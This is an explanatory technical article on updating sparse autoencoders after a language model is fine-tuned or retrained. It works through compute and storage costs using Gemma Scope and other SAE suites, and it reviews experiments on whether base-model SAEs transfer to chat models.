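# Updating Sparse Autoencoders After a Model Changes: Fine-Tuning the Old One or Training a New One, and What Each Costs

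## What a sparse autoencoder is and what an update has to pay for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can interpret. It takes the list of numbers that the larger model computes at one point in its processing and approximates that list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one recognizable thing, such as text inside quotation marks. Researchers train an SAE for one set of model weights, the numbers set during training, and developers change those weights whenever they train the model further. The SAE's owner then has to decide whether to keep using it, adjust it, extend it or train a new one, and these options differ greatly in cost.

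### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector, which a stack of layers then modifies. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which is the only channel from earlier layers to later ones. All these intermediate vectors are called activations, and an activation's width is how many numbers it holds.

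The individual numbers in an activation are mostly hard for a person to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work as long as few concepts are present at once. If the hypothesis holds, a useful list of directions has to have more entries than the activation has numbers, and only a few of them should be in use on any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions on a layer of 512 neurons.

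### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For an activation x, the SAE computes two things:

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

The first line is the encoder. Its matrix W has one row for each latent, or unit of the SAE, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero. The output, f(x), is a list of non-negative strengths, one per latent. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is one latent's direction, and the reconstruction x̂ sums these directions, weighted by their strengths. Both b and c are constant offsets. The columns of D make up the dictionary, and their number is the SAE's width. Many papers call a latent a feature. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a suite of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" to distinguish the learned unit from the concept that the model supposedly represents.

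Training adjusts W, D and the offsets to make a loss small. Lieberum and colleagues use

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and its coefficient λ sets how much the error can increase in exchange for using one fewer latent.

Suppose an activation of width two, x = (3, 4.2), and a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder rows equal the decoder directions, the offsets are zero, and σ sets every value below 5 to zero. The encoder computes 3, 4.2 and 5.16, and σ keeps only the last. The reconstruction is 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.10, 4.13), with a squared error of 0.0144. With λ = 0.1 and one active latent, the loss is 0.1144. An SAE that used the first two latents instead could reconstruct x perfectly, but its loss would be 0.2. The penalty therefore favors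 the single diagonal direction, which is the right choice if the model uses that direction for one concept.

Versions of the SAE differ mainly in σ and in the penalty. Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and penalized the sum of the strengths. That penalty also lowers the strengths of latents that should be active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with TopK, which keeps the k largest values and needs no penalty. Lieberum and colleagues use JumpReLU, the threshold rule from the example above, with a separately learned threshold for each latent.

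### How to tell a good SAE from a bad one

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. It means little without a measure of fidelity, since an SAE can always reconstruct better by activating more latents.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Many papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. If that fraction is 0.18, the explained variance is 82 percent.

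The increase in cross-entropy measures the damage to the language model itself. Cross-entropy is the model's average penalty for assigning low probability to the actual next token. The tester runs the model with the real activation replaced by x̂ and records how much the penalty rises. Lieberum and colleagues report the rise itself, whereas *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) reports it as a percentage of the original cross-entropy, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. Lieberum and colleagues found a consistently larger increase for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, despite roughly equal unexplained variance. They conjecture that an error in one block's output is small relative to the whole stream, while an error in the stream affects everything downstream.

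Some papers convert the increase in loss into "loss recovered", a percentage where 0 means as much damage as deleting the activation altogether. A score in the high nineties can still mean a large drop in performance, because deleting the residual stream is so destructive that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scores 98.2 percent. Yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

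Dead latents have stopped activating. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead when it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90 percent of latents die. They reduced the share to 7 percent in the 16-million-latent SAE by starting each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on the error the live ones leave. Bricken and colleagues instead reset dead latents during training, pointing them at data the SAE reconstructed badly. Dead latents use compute and memory but contribute nothing. They are also awkward to track after a model update, because a fine-tuning run of under 10 million tokens is too short for a latent to meet Gao and colleagues' definition.

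None of these numbers measures whether a latent still matches its description. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single, easily measured quantity to guide their work and found nothing satisfactory. A year later, Lieberum and colleagues still saw no consensus on a reliable metric. This matters for an updated SAE because reconstruction can recover while individual latents change meaning, and only checking the descriptions would reveal the change.

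### Why an SAE belongs to one set of weights

The encoder measures how far an activation points along each of a set of directions. When the model's weights change, the same text produces different activations, but the encoder's directions stay the same. Suppose an update moves the activation in the earlier example from (3, 4.2) to (3.4, 4). The third latent still fires, at 5.24, but the squared error rises from 0.0144 to 0.1024, about seven times as much. If the new model instead carries the same information with the two coordinates swapped, (4.2, 3), the third latent reaches only 4.92. No latent passes the threshold, so the reconstruction is zero.

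The swap is less artificial than it looks. Every block takes its input from the residual stream through a matrix of weights, so in principle one could rotate the whole stream, build the opposite rotation into all those matrices, and get a model that gives identical answers from entirely different activations. An SAE for the original would be useless on the copy. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates have special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. Still, that gives no reason to expect two separately trained models to represent the same concept in the same place.

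How much of an old SAE remains usable therefore depends on how the new weights were produced. A light fine-tune trains an existing model further on a modest amount of data, often for one task or writing style. The new model inherits the old coordinates, so it is reasonable to hope that most directions have hardly moved.

Full chat training turns a base model, pretrained on ordinary text, into a chat model that follows instructions. This training also starts from existing weights, but there is more of it. The text changes along with the weights, because the chat model mostly processes conversations, which may be rare in the data used to train the base model's SAE. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) address both changes by starting their chat-model SAEs from the base-model ones and fine-tuning them on responses that the chat models wrote.

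A newly pretrained model starts from random weights, so its predecessor's activation coordinates don't carry over, even if the two models share a product name and give similar answers. If the new model's activation width differs, the old encoder can't take its activations as input. An announcement of an "updated" model can refer to any of these cases, and anyone planning the interpretability budget needs to know which.

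### The four parts of the bill

Ghilardi and colleagues divide the compute for SAEs into generating a model's activations and training on them. A full accounting also includes storing the activations and labeling the latents.

Collecting activations means running the language model over text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The model need not run beyond the layer where the SAE sits, which gives

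collection ≈ 2 × (parameters below the layer) × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues estimate the parameter count of a transformer of standard proportions as roughly 12 × layers × width², excluding the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors. The estimate also ignores the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. They consider this safe when the width is much larger than a twelfth of the context length, which may not be true in very long conversations.

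Training the SAE costs more per parameter, since the computation also has to run backward to find out how each weight should change. *CWM* (2025) gives the usual derivation for a matrix of N weights: 2N FLOPs forward, then about twice that backward, for gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs. The sum is 6N per token. An SAE consists almost entirely of its two matrices, so

SAE parameters ≈ 2 × activation width × dictionary size

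SAE training ≈ 6 × (SAE parameters) × tokens

Storage is simple multiplication:

storage = tokens × activation width × bytes per number

The cost of labeling is the number of latents times the price of each description. One language model typically writes the description from examples, and another tests it on text that the first was not given.

For example, Ghilardi and colleagues calculate the size of an SAE for Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using an activation width of 4,096 and a dictionary 32 times as large, or 131,072 latents. This SAE has about 1.07 billion parameters. If it were placed above sixteen layers, the layers below it would hold about 3.2 billion parameters by the rule of Kaplan and colleagues.

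| Part of the bill | With 1 billion tokens | With 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs |
| Storing them at 4 bytes per number | 16 terabytes | 0.16 terabytes |
| Training the SAE | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs |
| Labeling every latent | 131,072 descriptions | 131,072 descriptions |

The two compute figures match because of the sizes chosen. Under these approximations, the ratio of collection compute to training compute is twice the number of layers below the SAE divided by the expansion factor (dictionary size over activation width), which here is 32/32. Running the model takes most of the compute for a narrow dictionary deep in a large model, while training the SAE takes most of it for a very wide dictionary near the bottom.

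Training a suite of SAEs, one for each layer, raises the share of compute spent on SAE training, because a single pass through the model supplies activations for every layer. Ghilardi and colleagues report 12.48 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for an SAE on each of the sixteen layers of Pythia-1B, a small open research model, with 1 billion tokens per SAE. The formulas give 14.5 × 10¹⁸, almost nine tenths of it for SAE training. That estimate is 16 percent too high, and the estimates for the two smaller Pythia models in the same paper are 14 and 15 percent too high. Most of the excess probably arises because the general rule includes a gradient with respect to the SAE's inputs, which is mostly unnecessary since those inputs are fixed data. Leaving it out removes a sixth of the SAE training compute and brings all three estimates within 3 percent of the published totals.

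An efficient implementation can reduce training compute much further. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the forward compute of a TopK SAE as proportional to the dictionary size plus k, because the decoder handles only the k active latents. With 65,536 latents and k = 50, the decoder accounts for less than 0.1% of that compute. Gao and colleagues also use this sparsity in the backward pass, so only the encoder's forward pass still has to process every latent. That pass is one sixth of the dense compute, so the theoretical reduction is up to a factor of six. The dense formula is therefore best treated as an upper limit on training compute.

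Storing activations is optional, and whether it is worth paying for depends on how often they will be reused. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) for 8 billion tokens at a single site of Gemma 2 9B, but they found that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again. That saving matters to a team that trains several SAEs on the same data with different settings. They add that generating activations on the fly makes more sense when the settings are known in advance, as they are in a short fine-tune that reuses the original run's settings. Activations saved before a model update don't help, because they came from the old weights.

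### What shrinks with the token budget

Collection, storage and SAE training all scale with the token budget, the number of tokens whose activations are used to train the SAE. Cutting the budget from 1 billion to 10 million divides all three by a hundred. It doesn't reduce labeling, which depends on the number of latents. A dictionary of 131,072 latents needs as many descriptions after a brief fine-tune as after a long run, unless the old descriptions still hold. Ghilardi and colleagues, who trained new SAEs throughout, tested descriptions for only 64 randomly chosen latents per SAE and cite the high cost of annotation as the main reason.

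Training an SAE from random weights takes more tokens and more compute per token when the dictionary is larger. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as the 0.6 power of the number of latents for GPT-2 small and the 0.65 power for GPT-4. Doubling the dictionary therefore roughly triples the dense compute needed to train to convergence, and it doubles the number of latents to label.

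### The routes

Keeping the old SAE unchanged after a model update takes the least work. The owner only needs to collect a small sample of activations from the new model, enough to measure explained variance and cross-entropy increase, and check as many of the SAE's feature descriptions as seems prudent.

Fine-tuning the old SAE, also called a warm start, continues training from its existing weights on activations from the updated model. The compute required depends on how few training tokens are enough. The amount of relabeling depends on how many latents keep their meaning during training, so a run that uses little compute can still require a lot of relabeling.

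An owner can also leave the existing latents unchanged and train new ones to capture what the model update introduced. Only the new latents need descriptions, provided the old ones still fire on the same things in the updated model.

Retraining means training from scratch, with random initial weights and a full token budget. It assumes nothing about how the old and new models are related, so it is the natural choice after a fresh pretraining run. The new latents have no fixed correspondence to the old ones. Even when a concept appears in both dictionaries, someone has to match the new latent to the old one or describe the new one again.

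## Gemma Scope: the cost of training a full suite from scratch

Training from scratch is the most expensive of these routes, and Gemma Scope is the best-documented case of what it costs to do this for every layer of a model. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the suite in July 2024 for Gemma 2, a family of open models with roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google has since released newer versions of both the models and the suite, but the original figures are still useful because the team published its compute, its storage and a list of the configurations it trained, which is enough to work out where the cost came from.

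### What the team trained

Gemma Scope has SAEs at three sites in each layer of the 2B and 9B models: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after that block. The team trained two SAEs at each site, one with 16,384 latents and a wider one with 65,536 latents for the 2B model and 131,072 for the 9B model. It also trained SAEs of other widths at one middle layer of each model, six SAEs with about a million latents, three SAEs for the 27B model, and six for the chat version of the 9B model.

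These configurations add up to 431 SAEs with 33.9 million latents, consistent with the published figures of "more than 400" and "more than 30 million". The team expects many of the latents to overlap. It trained each configuration at several sparsity levels, producing more than 2,000 SAEs in total, about five per configuration. It trained the narrow SAEs on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion and all the others on 8 billion.

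### Checking the two compute figures

In the paper, Lieberum and colleagues put the compute for Gemma Scope at over 20 percent of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In the announcement, they put it at about 15 percent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. Neither figure is in FLOPs.

GPT-3 is the easier one to convert because its paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives the training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs, based on 174.6 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. A fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs.

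*Gemma 2* (2024), the models' technical report, says that Gemma 2 9B has 8.32 billion parameters outside its embedding table and 0.92 billion in it, and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. The count should include the embedding table because the model uses it again to turn its final activation into a prediction.

6 × 9.24 billion × 8 trillion = 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs

Fifteen percent of this is 6.7 × 10²² FLOPs, or 21 percent of GPT-3's compute, so the two published figures agree. Leaving out the embedding table would give 19 percent, slightly under the stated 20, but the 15 percent figure is rounded.

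Google trained Gemma 2 9B by distillation, which means that it learned from the probabilities a larger model assigned to each possible next token. The 15 percent comparison excludes the compute used to produce those probabilities. If the larger model was the 27B one, as the technical report implies, running it over 8 trillion tokens took roughly another 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, and including them would halve the percentage.

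### Where the compute went

By the previous section's rule of 6 FLOPs per SAE parameter per token, training all 431 configurations once takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. That is only 4 percent of GPT-3's compute, so the published total must include the sparsity variants. Training each configuration at five sparsity levels brings the estimate to 6.0 × 10²² FLOPs, or 5.0 × 10²² without the gradient that SAE training mostly doesn't need. The rest of the published total may have gone to test runs and discarded SAEs, but the paper gives no breakdown.

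| Part of the suite | SAEs per sparsity level | Share of SAE training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 9B model, every layer and site, 131,072 latents | 126 | 50% |
| Both models, selected layers, about 1 million latents | 6 | 30% |
| 2B model, every layer and site, 65,536 latents | 78 | 9% |
| Both models, every layer and site, 16,384 latents | 204 | 4% |
| Everything else | 17 | 7% |

Almost half of the SAEs are narrow and together account for 4 percent of the compute, while six very wide ones account for 30 percent. Wider SAEs need more compute per token, and the widest were also trained on the most tokens. Covering every layer of the 9B model takes a lot of compute mainly when the SAEs have 131,072 latents.

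Running Gemma 2 took very little compute by comparison, since one pass over the text could supply activations for hundreds of SAEs. Collecting all the activations once should have taken about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, around 1 percent of the total. Lieberum and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens, short enough for the usual FLOP estimate to hold.

An extra 15 percent of compute may well be acceptable when pretraining a new model, but the proportion is far larger after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on a billion tokens would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The 9B model accounts for about three quarters of the suite's compute, so retraining its SAEs after such an update would take nearly 900 times as much compute as the update.

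### Rebuilding the storage figure

Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. They report about 17 pebibytes for 8 billion tokens at every site and layer of the 2B and 9B models. They stored each number in 4 bytes, at 32-bit precision.

The activation width varies by site. The residual stream and the MLP output are 3,584 numbers wide in the 9B model and 2,304 in the 2B model. The attention SAEs take as input the concatenated outputs of all the heads, before the layer's final linear transformation. This input is 4,096 numbers wide in the 9B model (16 heads of 256 each) and 2,048 in the 2B model (8 heads of 256 each).

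9B model: 42 layers × (4,096 + 3,584 + 3,584) = 473,088 numbers per token

2B model: 26 layers × (2,048 + 2,304 + 2,304) = 173,056 numbers per token

storage = 646,144 × 8 billion × 4 bytes = 18.4 pebibytes

Each token of text, usually a word or less, took up 2.6 megabytes on disk. The resulting total is 8 percent above the published 17 pebibytes. Rounding probably explains the gap, since the paper's figure of about 100 tebibytes per site for the 9B model gives a total of 17.2 pebibytes.

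The million-latent SAEs needed another 8 billion tokens at six sites, and the SAEs for the 27B model and the chat model needed their own activations. These add 1.2 pebibytes, for a total of 19.6. The team also mentions a generous buffer of tokens, which would easily account for the rest of the 20.

The storage needed for activations doesn't depend on dictionary width or sparsity, so the team could have trained twice as many SAEs at each site without storing more activations. Dropping a site or a layer would reduce storage, as would saving the activations at lower precision. Lieberum and colleagues found that running finished SAEs and the language model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, made a negligible difference. However, they did all their training in 32 bits, so it is unclear whether 16-bit activations would have been good enough to train on.

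### Why the team saved activations at all

The main reason was that the activations could be reused. The team trained about ten SAEs on each site's activations, covering two widths and about five sparsity levels, and wanted to be able to vary sparsity separately from other settings and retrain SAEs at will.

Shuffling is another reason to keep a stock of activations. Neighboring tokens come from the same document and tend to be similar, so a batch of consecutive activations represents the data poorly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) shuffled individual tokens when they trained a related tool at Anthropic, and found that performance was significantly worse without shuffling. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled within groups of about a million activations and guessed, without testing it, that a perfect shuffle would not help much. A million residual-stream activations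 from the 9B model take up about 14 gigabytes, so the buffer needed for shuffling fits in a server's memory and doesn't require petabytes of disk.

If activations aren't stored, the total compute depends on how many SAEs share each pass through the model. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents halfway up Gemma 2 9B, training on 8 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and generating the activations takes 6.7 × 10¹⁹. A separate pass for this SAE would therefore bring its total to two and a half times the compute of training alone. For a narrow dictionary at the same place, generating its 4 billion activations takes twelve times as much compute as training it. Separate passes for all the SAEs that cover every layer and site would add about 7 × 10²² FLOPs, slightly more than the published compute for the whole suite.

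At the other extreme, the team could have run each model once and trained all its SAEs at the same time. Generating activations would then take no more compute than it did with storage. But for the 9B model, this would mean keeping about 700 billion SAE parameters in memory for the two main widths alone, plus the extra values that the training algorithm stores for each parameter. Training the five sparsity variants of one dictionary together is a more practical compromise, and would reduce the added compute to about 1.4 × 10²².

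Reading activations from disk fast enough was also an engineering problem, because an SAE is a shallow network that processes data quickly and each activation is a long vector. On eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds with a dictionary of 131,072 latents. At that speed, a single SAE on the 9B model reads more than a gibibyte per second. The team therefore built servers that read each activation from disk once and passed it to several training jobs.

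### A smaller suite

At the same speed, training one such SAE on 8 billion tokens would take about a day on eight chips. Training 630 of them, to cover every layer and site of the 9B model at five sparsity levels, would take the same chips more than a year and a half. The table shows how quickly the required compute falls with less coverage. All rows are for Gemma 2 9B, with 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens.

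| Coverage | SAEs | SAE training, FLOPs | Collection, FLOPs | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer, three sites, five sparsity levels | 630 | 3.0 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 13.4 PiB |
| Every layer, residual stream, five sparsity levels | 210 | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 PiB |
| Every layer, residual stream, one sparsity level | 42 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 PiB |
| Three layers, residual stream, one sparsity level | 3 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.3 PiB |

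The three-layer suite needs less than 1 percent of the compute in the first row. Lieberum and colleagues made a similar cut for the chat version of the 9B model, training SAEs on the residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31. With so few SAEs, collecting activations again takes a large share of the compute, because reaching layer 31 means running three quarters of the model however many SAEs use the activations.

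Three layers may be enough to monitor a few known latents, but the team considered full coverage essential for the more ambitious forms of circuit analysis, which traces how latents in one layer influence those in later layers. Full coverage also leaves more than 30 million latents to describe, and none of these compute figures include that work.

### Other suites trained from scratch

The other large efforts of 2024 made different choices about coverage, which *Llama Scope* (2024) compares. Anthropic trained SAEs with 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the middle layer only. OpenAI also used a single layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. *Llama Scope* covers every layer of Llama-3.1 8B at four positions, with 32K and 128K latents. At one of these positions, it uses a transcoder, which predicts an MLP block's output from its input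 instead of reconstructing one activation.

The compute used to train SAEs for the two proprietary models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, is hard to estimate. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, but OpenAI hasn't published the model's activation width. By the dense formula, training that SAE would take as much compute as all of Gemma Scope if the width were between 8,000 and 9,000, although OpenAI's sparse methods could reduce the compute by up to a factor of six. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the ratio of dictionary size to activation width is also proprietary. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's dictionary were alive, so nearly two thirds of them contributed nothing.

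A year later, Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for training cross-layer transcoders on Gemma 2. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so it needs many decoder directions, which account for most of the compute. They estimate that training would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU at 50 percent efficiency for the 2B model, and about 3,844 hours for the 9B model. At the same rate, Gemma Scope would take 35,000 to 37,000 H100 hours and the three-layer suite about 130. Those conversions are optimistic for 32-bit training, which is slower on GPUs.

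SAE suites vary widely in scale. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions together. It typically trains 36 SAEs per model, covering six layers at six sparsity levels, using 150 million tokens and two A800 GPUs. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers only the residual stream, but does so at every layer of seven models with 2 to 35 billion parameters. Its 14 groups contain 544 SAEs, with about 37 million latents in total.

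| Effort | Year | Compute, FLOPs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 2024 | 6.3–6.7 × 10²² | Converted from published percentages |
| *Llama Scope* | 2024 | 1.0 × 10²¹ per billion tokens | Estimated from widths and sites |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 2B | 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ for 1 billion tokens | Published estimate |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 9B | 2025 | 6.9 × 10²¹ for 3 billion tokens | Published estimate |
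| *DLM-Scope*, one model | 2026 | 4 × 10¹⁸ for 150 million tokens | Estimated from file size |
| *Qwen-Scope*, seven models | 2026 | 1.5 × 10²¹ per billion tokens | Estimated from widths and layers |

The estimated rows cover only SAE training. *Qwen-Scope*'s description of training gives neither a token budget nor total compute. If each SAE was trained on 8 billion tokens, the full suite would have taken about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs, less than a fifth of Gemma Scope's total, even though it has more latents and covers models of up to 35 billion parameters. The total is lower because the suite covers one site per layer, has one or two sparsity levels per width, and includes no dictionary wider than 131,072 latents. The Qwen team trained on the base version of six of the seven models, all except Qwen3.5-27B. Anyone who works with the chat versions of those six has to decide whether the base-model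 SAEs are good enough.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) avoids training a separate SAE for each layer by adding a step that selects among nine candidate layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A run of about 100 million tokens took 7.91 hours on one A800 GPU. At that speed, the 8 billion tokens that Google used for most of its SAEs would take about 26 days.

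## Mistral-7B: 5 million tokens of fine-tuning against 800 million from scratch

When Gemma Scope came out, there was already some evidence that most of the compute for retraining an SAE could be avoided if the model had only been fine-tuned. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) took SAEs trained on three base models and tested them on the matching chat models. For the largest model, Mistral-7B, it also compared the old SAE, fine-tuned on 5 million tokens, with a new one trained on 800 million. The paper is an interim report and its models are small and old by now, but the experiment compares keeping, fine-tuning and retraining an SAE on the same activations.

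### The experiment

The main test used Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and its chat version, Mistral-7B Instruct. The team trained one SAE for each model on the residual stream entering layer 16, halfway through the model. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and a budget of 800 million training tokens. Both were trained on text from the Pile, a large public collection of mostly ordinary documents, so even the chat model's SAE was not trained on chat-formatted data.

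The team then continued training the base model's SAE on activations from the chat model, again using text from the Pile. They kept the original learning rate, warming it up over the first 5 percent of the run and decaying it to zero over the last 20 percent. They applied the sparsity penalty at full strength from the start instead of phasing it in, as they had in the original run.

They also cut the batch size from 4,096 activations to 256, so the short run still updated the SAE's weights about 19,500 times. That is a tenth as many updates as in the original run, on 1/160 of the tokens.

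Mistral-7B has the same number of layers and the same activation width as Llama-3.1 8B, so the worked example in the first section applies almost exactly. Collecting activations and training on them takes about 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for 800 million tokens and 6.4 × 10¹⁶ for 5 million. On one H100 GPU at 50 percent efficiency, the larger run would take nearly six hours and the smaller about two minutes, although batches of 256 would probably use the GPU less efficiently. Fine-tuning a single SAE saves only a few hours of GPU time, but the saving becomes important when a suite has hundreds of SAEs or the model changes often.

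The results below are for Mistral-7B Instruct on text from the Pile, with no tokens excluded.

| SAE | Tokens from the chat model | L0 | Cross-entropy increase | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 800 million | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |
| Base-model SAE, unchanged | 0 | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base-model SAE, fine-tuned | 5 million | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |

### Why the unchanged SAE did badly

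The old SAE's explained variance fell to 32.2 percent, but fewer than 1 percent of tokens accounted for most of the drop, so the low figure is weak evidence that the SAE no longer suited the model.

A few tokens have much longer activation vectors than the rest. Kissane and colleagues scaled Mistral's activations to an average length of 64 and counted any longer than 200 as outliers. In the chat model, 0.22 percent of tokens were outliers. About half were the marker that opens each text, and nearly all the rest were newlines. The base model had outliers in similar places, but each SAE failed on the outliers of the model it wasn't trained on.

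The encoder's outputs grow with the length of the activation, so a very long activation in an unfamiliar direction can switch on a great many latents at once. The L0 figures suggest that this happened. Excluding the outliers, which are only 0.22 percent of tokens, lowers the unchanged SAE's L0 from 170 to 126, so the outliers must activate about 20,000 latents each on average. The decoder then adds up all of those latents' directions, and including the outliers makes the average squared error more than 500 times as large. When the SAE's output replaces the real activations, these errors also spread to the rest of the text, since later tokens take in information from earlier ones.

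Without the outliers, the unchanged SAE explains 60.9 percent of the variance and increases cross-entropy by 0.10. Excluding them hardly affects the SAE trained from scratch, which still explains about 69 percent of the variance and increases cross-entropy by 0.08. Anyone willing to leave those few activations alone could therefore have kept the old SAE without any training, with about the same increase in cross-entropy as the fine-tuned one. On ordinary tokens, the main benefit of fine-tuning was probably greater sparsity, with 86 latents per token instead of 126. The fine-tuned SAE also explained slightly more of the variance.

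The outliers may also have been easy to learn. An activation in these models depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the opening marker produces the same activation every time it comes first. At the measured rate, 5 million tokens contain about 11,000 outliers, and around half could be nearly identical. That would help explain why such a short run fixed the problem.

### How close the fine-tuned SAE came

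Kissane and colleagues describe the fine-tuned SAE as comparable in quality to the one trained from scratch. Fine-tuning closed about nine tenths of the gap between the unchanged SAE and the new one on explained variance, but only half of the gap on cross-entropy.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the fine-tuned SAE, which averaged 15 fewer active latents per token. The gap would probably be smaller at equal L0. Confirming this would require several SAEs of each kind at different sparsity levels, and the team trained only one of each.

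The team avoided the problem in a second run, which fine-tuned an SAE for Qwen1.5 0.5B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, on 2.5 million activations from its chat version. The fine-tuned SAE and the one trained from scratch both had an L0 of 28. The fine-tuned SAE increased cross-entropy by 0.39 and explained 74.2 percent of the variance, while the new one increased cross-entropy by 0.43 and explained 76.2 percent. This is better evidence than the Mistral result that the two methods give "comparable" results, though it still comes from a single SAE at a single layer.

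Both experiments used a middle layer of the residual stream, so they give little evidence about attention and MLP outputs or about layers near either end of the model. The team didn't optimize the fine-tuning settings, and the Mistral run was their first attempt, so better fine-tuning might well narrow the gap further, as they suspected.

The choice of text is a more serious limitation. To test the SAEs on conversations, the team had Mistral-7B Instruct answer about 50 instructions and ran the SAEs on the answers, again excluding outliers. The SAE trained from scratch explained only 54.4 percent of the variance and increased cross-entropy by 0.30. The unchanged SAE explained 49.7 percent and increased cross-entropy by 0.33. Those increases are large compared with the model's original cross-entropy of 0.16, which was low because the model had always chosen the most likely next token. The two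 SAEs still performed similarly, but both did worse than on the Pile. The team did not report this test for the fine-tuned SAE.

They also didn't check whether the fine-tuned SAE's latents were as easy to interpret as the new one's, or whether they had kept their old meanings. They acknowledge that a less interpretable SAE would be less useful even at a similar L0. Interpretability and stable meanings may matter more than a few hundredths of cross-entropy to an owner with 131,000 latent descriptions to maintain.

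Better scores on the usual measures don't guarantee a more useful SAE. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a later paper, compared SAEs for base models with SAEs for fine-tuned models at recognizing machine-generated text. The SAEs for the fine-tuned models had much lower L0 and reconstruction error on average, but the base-model SAEs were far better at the task. The SAEs came from different models, so this isn't a direct test of fine-tuning an SAE.

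### The failure on Gemma v1 2B

The title includes "usually" because of the third model, Gemma v1 2B, which is one generation older than the models in Gemma Scope. Using the base model's SAE in the chat version raised cross-entropy from 3.13 to 10.12. Deleting the activation would have raised it to 12.45. These figures exclude the outliers, so outliers can't explain the increase.

The best available explanation came from Tom Lieberum, later the lead author of the Gemma Scope paper, who found that the weights of Gemma v1 2B and its chat version were unusually far apart for a base model and its fine-tuned version. This fits the first section's reasoning that an SAE depends on the new model keeping the old one's coordinates. But the evidence is a correlation across a handful of models, and nobody in the study varied the weight distance to see when transfer breaks down. The team also did not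 fine-tune the Gemma SAE, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning would have made it work on the chat model.

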